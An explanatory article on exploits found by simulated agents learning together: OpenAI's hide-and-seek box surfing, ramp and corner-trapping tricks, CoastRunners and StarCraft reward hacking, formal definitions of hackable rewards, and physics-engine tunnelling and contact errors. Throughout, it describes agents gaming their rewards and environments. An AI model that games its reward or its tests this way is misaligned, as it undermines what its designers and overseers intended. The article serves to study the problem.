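# Exploits that emerge when simulated agents learn together: box surfing, physics glitches and unintended team strategies

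## What counts as an exploit when several agents learn together?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' walled shelter. The researchers had not planned for this move and had expected the players to run out of new strategies before it appeared (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*).

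Researchers usually call a learned behaviour an exploit if it earns reward in a way the designer did not intend and would reject. They also use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming. Programs that learn alone have produced exploits for decades. Deciding what counts as an exploit is harder when several programs learn in the same simulation, because each is part of the environment in which the others learn.

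### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

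Put formally, training looks for the policy π with the highest value

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over chance events. The designer's purpose enters this formula only through r. If the designer cares about something that never changes the reward, training has no reason to preserve it.

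Agents often reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. Designers then add shaped rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving a mug closer to its target. These speed up learning, but an agent can then learn to maximise them instead of achieving the goal.

### Several learners in one world

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes the environment look unstable to each agent. A tactic that worked early in training may fail later because another agent has changed its policy, even though the rules and physics are the same.

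A common way to train competitors is self-play, in which agents play against current or past copies of themselves. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine, where one side freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then the roles swap. A well-known weakness of this routine is that a side can learn to beat one particular opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so many projects keep a pool of past opponents and pick the harder ones more often.

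Competition can also produce an autocurriculum, a sequence of new problems that the learners create for one another as they adapt. Because no designer writes these problems, nobody can check them for loopholes beforehand.

Agents on the same side usually share a team reward. In hide-and-seek, every hider earned +1 while all hiders were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. A hider that stood idle inside a shelter therefore earned as much as the teammate that had built it. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared reward, and it gets harder as teams grow.

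A single controller for the whole team would have to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions. Ten agents with five possible actions each have nearly ten million joint actions at every step. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the most common way to avoid this problem. During training, the learning software may use any available information, including the full state of the simulation and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

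Hide-and-seek followed this pattern. Each player's policy received readings from 30 range sensors, and it received data about objects and other players only when they were in the player's line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. A second network, the critic, which was used only in training, estimated how much reward was still to come and had access to everything in the simulation. Agents trained this way can coordinate without exchanging messages because training has already fitted their policies to one another.

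### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into two broad groups. One group, reward exploits, takes advantage of a gap between the reward and the task it stands for. Their plainest example is a lone agent in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers used the game score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Teams also find reward exploits. In the strategy game StarCraft II, one team let damaged enemies recover so that it could earn reward for hitting them again.

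An environment exploit takes advantage of a flaw or omission in the simulator's physics, rules or software, even though the reward may describe the goal accurately. The box-riding seekers were rewarded for finding hiders and did find them, but the designers had wrongly assumed how players could move.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues had already made nearly the same distinction in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), for programs that breed and select candidate solutions instead of training one agent. They separated cases where the experimenters had measured the wrong thing from cases where evolution had found a bug in the simulator or the hardware.

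The division is useful because it suggests whether to repair the reward or the simulator. But Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. In CoastRunners, for example, the same reward would probably not have led the boat to go round in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. Another StarCraft team learned to walk out of the area that the learning software controlled, and the game's built-in AI then took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues list this as an environment exploit because the designers changed the area's boundary, but they add that they would have listed it as a reward exploit if the designers had penalised the agents instead.

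Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, go further and treat the reward and the choice of training environment as two parts of one task specification. They argue that a simulator bug matters because it exposes a false assumption, and that designers can make false assumptions about the real world just as easily. This seems the better account of the cause, but the two labels are still useful to someone fixing a faulty simulation.

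### When more reward means a worse result

For reward exploits there is a precise definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions: the proxy, which training maximises, and the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

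J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

With J₁ as the proxy, changing from policy π to π′ raises the reward used in training but lowers the reward that matters. One example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic only) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
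| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

Training on the proxy favours the first policy, but the owner would be better off with the second. An incomplete proxy does not always cause this problem. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, it never reverses the true ranking of two policies, because cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for one neglected room, which produces a tie. A proxy that includes every room can still be hackable if its weights are wrong. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

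These examples allow only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Real agents have far more, and many choose their actions partly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Randomised policies can shift these frequencies slightly in any feasible direction. If neither reward is constant and the two rank policies differently, some shift raises a policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

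This doesn't mean that every practical reward will lead to harmful behaviour in training. The definition depends only on whether a harmful pair of policies exists, not on whether training would ever move from the better one to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues describe it as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. It counts a policy as reward hacking only if it was optimised for the proxy and does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition. It's also closer to what an engineer would worry about, which is a trained system that does worse than the one it replaces.

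Both definitions carry over to a team with a shared reward if π stands for the joint policy, the set of all the agents' policies. With opponents, however, the value of a seeker's policy depends on which hiders it meets, so the same trick can raise or lower the true reward at different points in training. Environment exploits fit the definitions only if the true reward includes things the designer never thought to state. The hide-and-seek reward covered visibility and penalized straying too far from the play area. Box riding counts as a loss of true reward only if the true reward also covers moving in a physically sensible way.

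### Unintended by whom?

Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit therefore depends on what the designer wanted, which the training process has no access to. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two surprising behaviours. One is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to play that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some onlookers suspected an operator's error, but the move turned out to be pivotal, and players have since studied it. The other behaviour comes from a simulated robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

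AlphaGo and the block-stacking system both found an unexpected way to a high score. People admire AlphaGo's move because it helped to win under the rules of Go, as its designers wanted, but they reject flipping the block because the designers wanted a stack. Krakovna and colleagues place the two solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. They add that the judgement can depend on the purpose of the work, since flipping the block is a good sign if the aim is to test how well a learning algorithm maximises a given reward.

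Competitive games have produced many unexpected strategies that people admire. The poker program Libratus made enormous bets into small pots, which strong players associated with bad play, but professionals later adopted the tactic. Box riding is harder to classify. Baker and colleagues present it as the fifth of six stages of emergent strategy, and so as part of their evidence that competition produces sophisticated tool use. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploited weakness, because the designers had hoped for strategies that a human might try. Both descriptions are accurate. The behaviour is a success in research on open-ended learning, but it would be useless as training for a robot that must push real boxes.

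A behaviour is an exploit only relative to a stated purpose, and surprise alone does not make it one. Anyone counting exploits in a trained team needs to first state the team's purpose, preferably before watching it.

### Where the documented cases come from

Most of what researchers know about exploits comes from collected anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as "greatest hits". By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and contributors. Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts, 16 of them new, from across machine learning. Their call asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and they also approached researchers who had told them such stories in person.

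This way of collecting favors striking cases over dull ones. Nobody submits a training run in which the agents did what the designer wanted or merely performed badly. There is also a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues explain that many exploits go unreported because researchers tend to treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the experiment that finally worked. Since an unknown number of exploits are missing and nobody has counted the runs without any, we can't use the collections to calculate how often exploits occur.

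The nearest thing to a measured rate of reward hacking comes from an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022). As Skalse and colleagues summarise it, the experimenters wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Because these tests were deliberately constructed, the result is little evidence of how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary projects. There is even less evidence for teams. Of the twelve accounts that Dharna and colleagues give in their chapter on reward hacking, four involve several agents trained together by reinforcement learning, and two of those four come from the same StarCraft benchmark.

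## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn to do, and in what order?

The 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is an unusually well-documented case of agents pushing one another to find exploits, because the researchers tracked both teams over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools, without any reward for touching them. The agents did learn to use tools, and they also found several loopholes in the simulated world that the researchers had not been looking for.

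### The game

Each game, or episode, ran in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how bodies move and collide. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. The layout of fixed walls and rooms changed with each game.

The agents were spheres that could move, grab and lock, in any combination, at any time step. The move action applied a horizontal force to the agent and a torque that turned it. The grab action bound the agent to the nearest object until the agent let go. The lock action fixed an object in place, and only the team that had locked it could unlock it. An agent could grab or lock only nearby objects in front of it.

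An episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. In the remaining 144 steps, each team received its reward of plus or minus 1 at every step. An agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square received a penalty of 10.

A hider that dragged a box into a doorway at the start of the preparation phase therefore had to wait almost 100 steps for any reward. Training could still link the action to the reward because the discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away counted for 0.998⁹⁶, or about 83 percent, of an immediate one.

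All the agents used the same policy network. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, the same six stages appeared but took more games.

### Six stages

| Stage | Team that changed | New behaviour | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee, seekers pursue | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders | Move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
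| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | Bring a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building the fort | About 458 million |

The first five rows are based on Baker and colleagues. The count for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later than they do, at almost 390 million games.

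Most of these moves would have helped little if they had come earlier. While hiders ran about in the open, a seeker could catch them by chasing and had no use for a ramp. The hiders were losing, though, so anything that blocked a seeker's view helped them. *AutoDIME* (2022), which trained two hiders against two seekers in a simpler arena, shows the pattern in the hiders' reward. The reward fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders barricaded themselves in, fell again once the seekers used ramps, and recovered when the hiders took the ramps away.

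Once the hiders had finished a fort, the seekers lost steadily, and chasing could not change that. A ramp could now help, but only if a seeker moved it to the right wall and climbed over. Completing only half of that sequence brought no reward, which probably explains why the seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn it. The hiders learned to counter it within 10 million episodes. They already knew how to drag and lock boxes, and only had to do the same with ramps.

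Ramp defence then created the conditions for box surfing. While seekers could push a ramp up to the fort, they had little reason to try anything more complicated. The hiders stopped this by locking the two ramps at the edge of the arena, but seekers could still climb them. Seekers could also still move any box the hiders had not locked, so they could bring one to a ramp and use the ramp to climb onto it.

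The final defence only partly worked. Locking every box takes time, and the hiders still had only 96 steps. Teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. Baker and colleagues think this was because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Surfing presumably still worked for the seekers in those games.

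The researchers tracked the stages by measuring how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked. Fort building was clear in these measurements, but box surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase, so it would have been hard to identify from the measurements alone.

Follow-up tests suggest that the agents understood tools less well than this sequence might imply. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five separate tasks and compared them with new networks that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks, two of which mainly tested memory and navigation. In the task closest to their old game, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the new networks and reached the same final reward. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the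 original game to be reused easily.

### How much training the stages took

Baker and colleagues give two different figures for how many episodes the agents needed to learn ramp defence. The counts in their description of the stages add up to about 110 million (25 + 75 + 10). When they discuss the effect of scale, they write that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, over 34 hours. Those episode and frame counts are consistent with each other, since 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps make 31.75 billion frames. Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference of about 22 million episodes between the two figures.

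The two figures probably mark different moments. The stage descriptions give round numbers for when a behaviour emerged. The 132.3 million comes from a comparison of training set-ups, which OpenAI's announcement post describes as measuring time to "convergence". That suggests the point at which ramp defence had become established. If so, the hiders began to defend against ramps at around 110 million episodes and did so reliably by about 130 million.

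At the default model's pace of 3.9 million episodes an hour, box surfing would have appeared after about four days and surf defence after nearly five. Ramp defence had emerged about 30 percent of the way through the training that led to surfing. The researchers would have missed the exploit if they had stopped when they thought the game was exhausted.

Progress also depended on how much experience went into each update of the network. The default batch contained 64,000 short pieces of play. Halving it barely changed the number of episodes needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached ramp defence in the time allowed. They also failed to get past ramp use when the critic could see only what the agent saw. A small or poorly equipped training run can therefore look free of exploits because the agents have not learned enough to find them.

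### How a seeker rides a box

In one game that Baker and colleagues illustrate, a single hider locks both ramps and shuts itself in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker drags a square box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box and uses its move action, which slides the box across the floor with the seeker on top. At the edge of the fort, the seeker jumps in.

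Seekers needed the ramp because the boxes were too high to climb from the floor. According to Quanta Magazine, a seeker riding a box could look over walls while moving.

Two features of the game made this possible. The move action pushed the agent even when it was not on the ground, and the grab action tied the agent to the box. Some invented numbers show how they combine. Let the seeker have a mass m of 40 kg and the box a mass M of 60 kg. The move action supplies a force F of 300 newtons, and friction f between the box and the floor resists with 200 newtons. The grab makes seeker and box move as one body, so their acceleration is

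a = (F − f) / (m + M) = (300 − 200) / (40 + 60) = 1 m/s².

After two seconds, the seeker and the box are moving at 2 metres per second. The seeker pulls the box forward through the grab with 260 newtons, of which 200 overcome friction and 60 accelerate the box. The other 40 newtons of the move force accelerate the seeker.

A real person standing on the box could also pull it forward with 260 newtons, but the box would pull the person back just as hard. These forces cancel for the person and box together, and nothing else pushes the pair forward, so F is zero in the equation and the box stays where it is. Someone might shuffle a light box along by jerking their weight about, using friction with the floor, but to glide across a room they would need to push against something outside the pair, such as the floor, using a pole.

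The simulated seeker didn't need to push against anything, because the simulator applied the 300-newton force directly to it. This is a reasonable shortcut for an agent on the floor. A walking person pushes backwards on the ground and the ground pushes them forwards, so a simple forward force gives roughly the right motion without simulating legs. The shortcut fails once the agent stands on something that can slide.

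Baker and colleagues trace box surfing to the movement action. Later writers often attribute it to the physics engine instead. Dharna and colleagues call it "a bug in the physics simulator", although they also quote OpenAI's explanation that agents could apply a force to themselves while off the ground. In a September 2019 tweet, which The Sociable reproduced, OpenAI encouraged the looser description by saying that the agents had used tools "to break our simulated physics".

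The original explanation is better. As far as anyone has reported, MuJoCo correctly calculated the motion produced by the force it was given. In their closing discussion, Baker and colleagues also list surfing separately from cases in which agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation, such as when the hiders forced ramps out through the arena walls.

A more accurate physics engine would not stop the seekers from surfing. A better repair would be to apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. This would change nothing on the floor, which can't move. On a box, 300 newtons backwards would cancel the seeker's 300 newtons forwards, and the surfing would stop. Baker and colleagues describe no such repair. They kept surfing in the game and reported the hiders' response as the sixth stage.

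### Hiders that ran away for ever

The researchers did intervene against another exploit, in which some hiders picked up an object and ran far away while holding it between themselves and the seekers. The reward depended only on whether a seeker could see them, so this worked as well as hiding in a well-built fort.

Accounts of the episode differ. Baker and colleagues mention briefly that hiders ran away from the environment while shielding themselves with boxes. According to a caption from OpenAI's announcement, preserved in a Packt Hub report, this happened "in rare cases" when there was no explicit penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues (2026) describe an early build without boundaries, in which the hiders always won by running off backwards while holding a wall. They say the researchers added both walls around the arena and the penalty, and they presume the penalty was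 a backup in case the agents escaped.

Some of these differences can be reconciled. Agents could not move the walls in the published game, so the "wall" may well have been one of the elongated boxes. "In rare cases" is harder to reconcile with "always". Perhaps few training runs discovered the trick, but hiders that had discovered it could not lose. The 2019 sources should be given more weight on how often it happened because they are closer to the event. All the accounts that mention a remedy include the penalty.

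The size of the penalty makes sense if it applied at every step, as the other rewards did. A hider in full view lost 1 per step, so losing about 10 per step outside the permitted square would have made running away much worse than being seen. A one-time penalty of 10 would have been a weak deterrent, because staying hidden instead of being seen is worth 2 per step, and a fleeing hider would have made up the loss in five steps.

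The repair also added a rule that the designers had taken for granted. Children playing hide-and-seek know not to leave the neighbourhood, but the first version of the reward included no such limit.

### Seekers walled into a corner

In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues added food to the arena to see whether they could influence where the hiders built. In one version, the hiders earned extra reward for eating, but only while all of them were out of sight. They learned to build their fort around the food, as the researchers had hoped. In another version, each pellet disappeared when eaten and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. The hiders learned to enclose the whole square when its sides were a fifth of the arena's length. When the researchers enlarged it to a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

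In the food-protection game, three hiders had to guard 50 pellets, scattered over a large central square, from two seekers instead of hiding. Each pellet a seeker collected gave the seekers a reward of 3 and the hiders a reward of -3. The arena had outer walls and seven elongated boxes. For the first 100 of the 200 steps only the hiders could move, and for the last 60 they had to stand still while the seekers collected food. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build one large fort around as much of the food as possible.

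After about 70 billion time steps of training, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers instead of building such a fort. They looked for the seekers during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not yet move. Two hiders pushed them across the floor into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then quickly closed the trap with a box without blocking the other two hiders' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes so that the seekers could not escape.

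Trapping the seekers in a corner was easier than building a fort around the food, which would have needed barriers on every side of a large area. A corner already has two walls, so the hiders only had to close off a space big enough for two seekers. If the trap held, it protected all 50 pellets.

The designers had immobilised the seekers by taking away their ability to act, but had not fixed their bodies in place, so a hider could push them like boxes. This seems to have made no difference that the researchers thought worth reporting in the ordinary game, but it became decisive when the hiders' reward depended on where the seekers could go.

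Baker and colleagues call the behaviour "completely surprising" and present it as further evidence that self-play produces complex behaviour. The hiders did their job perfectly under the rules of the game, but the game failed to teach agents to build large structures, which was the original aim.

The researchers also varied a penalty that discouraged hiders from standing too close to the outer walls. In the version described above, it applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the hiders found the trap in half the training time, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When it applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. Changing the penalty altered how the hiders carried out the strategy but didn't prevent it, because they could still push the seekers.

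### What other groups have reproduced

Later projects have reproduced the early stages several times. The closest replication is in *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning. It used the same game settings, network design and training settings as OpenAI. Its agents progressed through running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence, and reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI's. They also reached it in an arena twice the size. But the experiment treated ramp defence as the endpoint, and *SRL* attributes only four stages to the original work, which had six. It therefore provides good evidence for the first four stages but almost none about surfing.

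Other projects used a simpler arena that Baker and colleagues had also tried, with a single room in one corner. The agents in *AutoDIME* and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) went through four stages there. The second project started many training games from situations where the agents still had most to learn, and needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play. Seekers have little chance to surf in this arena. In *AutoDIME*, the hiders pull the ramp inside their barricade, so the seekers have nothing to climb. The subgame experiment had only one box, and the hiders needed it to block the door.

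*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) departs much further from the original. Its agents could fly, so the researchers left out ramps. They also added extra rewards and trained the agents in a series of increasingly difficult arenas. The agents learned to chase and to build shelters. The researchers present this as a large gain in speed, with shelters after 2.3 million steps instead of OpenAI's 25 million, but OpenAI's figure counts episodes, and 25 million episodes contain 6 billion steps. The game and the rewards also differed, so the comparison shows little about how efficient either method is.

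The newest version, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), used a pretrained AI model that plays by writing short programs and receives computer-generated images of the arena. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker separately review what happened and add written lessons to a playbook for the next round. The hiders were building shelters by round 4 and the seekers were using ramps by round 10, within 50 games. Chi, Miao and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with OpenAI's 100 million episodes, because their model had already learned about ramps and walls in its earlier training. OpenAI's agents started with random networks.

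None of these replications reports box surfing, but this is weak evidence against the original finding because most of them ended too early or lacked the necessary objects. The result was fairly robust within OpenAI. Baker and colleagues plot three separate training runs, and all six stages also appeared when each agent had its own network and in two less varied versions of the game. Still, every documented case of surfing comes from the same group and the same software.

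Outsiders have had trouble repeating the full experiment. OpenAI released some trained policies and the code that builds the arenas, but it never open-sourced its large-scale training system, and *SRL* notes that it did not disclose how much computing it had used. In May 2024 a user was still asking on OpenAI's code page whether anyone could reproduce the training. Simulation is no longer a serious obstacle, because Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment to run at more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, the 380 million episodes that preceded box surfing would take about 13 hours to simulate, not counting the time to train the networks.

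## How do flaws in a physics engine become strategies?

Box surfing came from the way OpenAI's designers let agents move. Two other hide-and-seek exploits depended on how the simulator handled contact between objects. Hiders forced ramps out of the arena, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and flew upwards.

### Time steps and overlaps

A physics engine calculates motion in fixed time steps, usually a few milliseconds long, rather than continuously. If h is the step length and a is a body's acceleration, the standard method adds h·a to the body's velocity, then moves the body by h times the new velocity.

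MuJoCo is the physics engine behind hide-and-seek. At every step, as MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter explains, it works out where every body is, lists the shapes that touch or overlap, calculates the forces between them and then moves the bodies. Unless the user adds a safety margin, a wall exerts no force on an approaching object until the two are already in contact.

Engines differ in how they push overlapping bodies apart. Some treat contacts as hard and try to remove any overlap at once. Friction between hard bodies is very difficult to calculate exactly, so these engines approximate it. MuJoCo treats contacts as soft, because real materials also give a little under pressure. Each contact acts roughly like a damped spring. Users set a time constant T (0.02 seconds by default), which controls how quickly the spring removes an overlap. They also set an impedance d between 0 and 1, which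 controls how strongly the contact resists. By default, d rises from 0.9 to 0.95 as the overlap grows.

For a body under a steady load, with standard damping and constant impedance, the MuJoCo documentation gives the depth of the overlap as

r = a·(1 − d)·T²,

where a is the acceleration the body would have if the contact were not there. An object resting on the floor would otherwise fall at 9.8 m/s², so with d at 0.95 it sinks in by 9.8 × 0.05 × 0.02², or about 0.2 millimetres. Nobody watching would notice. The documentation describes a newer engine than the one OpenAI used in 2019, but that one also had soft contacts.

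### Passing through a wall between two steps

Suppose a ball 4 centimetres across flies at 20 m/s towards a wall 5 centimetres thick, and the engine uses a step of 5 milliseconds. The ball moves 10 centimetres per step. If its front is half a centimetre short of the wall at one step, its back is half a centimetre beyond the wall at the next. The engine never checks while the two overlap, so the ball passes through the wall, which engineers call tunnelling.

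The engine misses the wall completely only if the ball travels more than 9 centimetres in one step, the combined thickness of the wall and the ball. Here, a complete miss also requires the ball to be less than 1 centimetre from the wall before that step, which happens about one time in ten if the timing is random. In another 45 percent of cases, the engine detects an overlap, but only after the ball's centre has passed the middle of the wall. An engine that separates bodies by the shortest route will then push the ball out on the far side. An agent that learned to control the gap could therefore get through every time.

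A step of 2 milliseconds would solve the problem for hard contacts, since the engine would always detect the contact while the ball's centre was still on the near side. Soft contacts need more than a short step, because they let a body sink into the wall. The equation for a damped spring implies that a body arriving at speed v sinks in by up to vT/e, where T is the contact's time constant and e is about 2.72. With MuJoCo's default time constant, a ball at 20 m/s would sink in by 15 centimetres, three times the thickness of this wall.

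Game developers have long known about tunnelling. In the talk *Continuous Collision*, Catto (2013), a programmer at the games company Blizzard, lists several remedies: thicker floors, a speed limit, extra contact points placed ahead of a moving object, or a calculation of the exact moment of impact. Each has drawbacks. For example, the extra contact points can make objects hit invisible walls, and calculating exact impact times takes so much computing that the game Diablo 3 did it only for collisions between moving and fixed objects. Catto's own method misses some glancing collisions, which he accepted because players never notice them. *Troubleshooting physics issues*, a help page for the current game engine Godot, still recommends thicker shapes when exact checks fail.

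A tolerance chosen for human players may be a poor one for training. A learning agent can benefit from a missed collision without noticing it.

### Squeezing through a wall

An object can also go through a wall slowly if something keeps pushing it. Suppose a box 20 centimetres wide is pushed against a wall 10 centimetres thick, hard enough to accelerate the box at 40 m/s² if the wall weren't there. With T at 0.02 seconds and d at 0.95, the formula for a steady load gives an overlap of 0.8 millimetres, so the box stays on its own side.

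If a designer chooses much softer contacts, with T at 0.1 seconds and d at 0.5, the same push drives the box 40 × 0.5 × 0.1² metres, or 20 centimetres, into the wall. At 15 centimetres, the centre of the box passes the middle of the wall, and the shortest way out is now on the far side. The contact force therefore reverses direction and helps push the box through.

At the stiffer settings, the same effect would require a push of more than 7,500 m/s², over 750 times the acceleration of gravity. But several contacts at once can weaken a wall. According to *DeVI* (2026), a project on simulated hands that handle objects, engines approximate contact forces over a fixed number of rounds. Some overlap between objects always remains, and it gets worse when the engine must resolve many contacts in one step.

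### Contacts that add energy

If an engine pushes a body out of an overlap within a single time step, the body leaves at a speed of roughly the overlap's depth divided by the step's duration. Its kinetic energy comes from the correction, so no object in the simulation has to supply it.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such an error in tests of robot-control models. In one episode, a simulated robot put a can into a basket and let go. During the next 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it, and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had falsely detected that the can was inside the basket's wall when the two were not touching. The benchmark counted this as the robot's failure. Across 99 such errors in the same task, the median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. Correcting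 an overlap of that size in one step gives an object a speed of 5.4 m/s, enough to throw it about 1.5 metres into the air.

The researchers then placed the can in its basket in 300 slightly different positions, without a robot, and varied how the engines removed overlaps. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed |
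|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark's own settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Physics engines commonly cap the speed at which overlapping bodies are pushed apart. Rapier, another physics engine, has such a cap to prevent explosive separations, according to its *Integration parameters* page. But slower correction leaves bodies overlapping for longer, and in MuJoCo the depth of a steady overlap grows with the square of the time constant. Softening contacts to stop objects from being thrown therefore makes it easier to squeeze them through walls.

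### What happened to the ramps

Evidence on the two ramp exploits is limited. Packt Hub preserves OpenAI's captions, in which the hiders "abuse contact physics" to remove ramps from the play area. Baker and colleagues also call this an exploit of inaccurate physics. Neither source explains which inaccuracy the hiders used.

Tunnelling is an unlikely cause, because an agent running at 3 m/s advances only 6 millimetres during a 2-millisecond step, much less than the size of a ramp. Squeezing is more likely, since hiders could push a ramp against a wall for as long as they liked. At MuJoCo's default settings, a steady push against a flat wall would not force it through, so either the contacts were much softer than that or something else weakened them. This could plausibly have happened in a corner of the arena, where a ramp would touch two walls, the floor and the hiders pushing it. Engines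 resolve such crowded contacts badly.

Throwing the ramps out of the arena helped the hiders. A ramp outside was as useless to the seekers as a locked one, and they could not use it later to climb onto a box. The hiders could do this without penalty because the penalty for leaving the play area applied only to agents.

According to the caption, seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, but it gives no cause. The agent or the ramp may have sunk into the wall, and the engine may then have pushed them apart, partly upwards. At the default settings, a run at 3 m/s would produce an overlap of about 2 centimetres. But the launch may not have needed a contact error. The wall stops the ramp from sliding away, so the slope turns the seeker's forward motion into upward motion while the move action keeps pushing. Without any further push, a seeker running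 at 5 m/s could rise 1.3 metres.

A recording could show whether a seeker gained more energy than its own move force supplied. If it did, the rest must have come from the contact. Zhou and colleagues use a similar test for thrown objects, comparing an object's speed with the speed that gravity and the robot's movement could produce.

### Earlier cases with a single learner

Neither kind of flaw requires an opponent. Karl Sims found several while breeding simulated creatures for *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994). His program generated bodies and control systems at random, tested how well each creature swam, walked or jumped, and produced the next generation from the best performers, adding small random changes.

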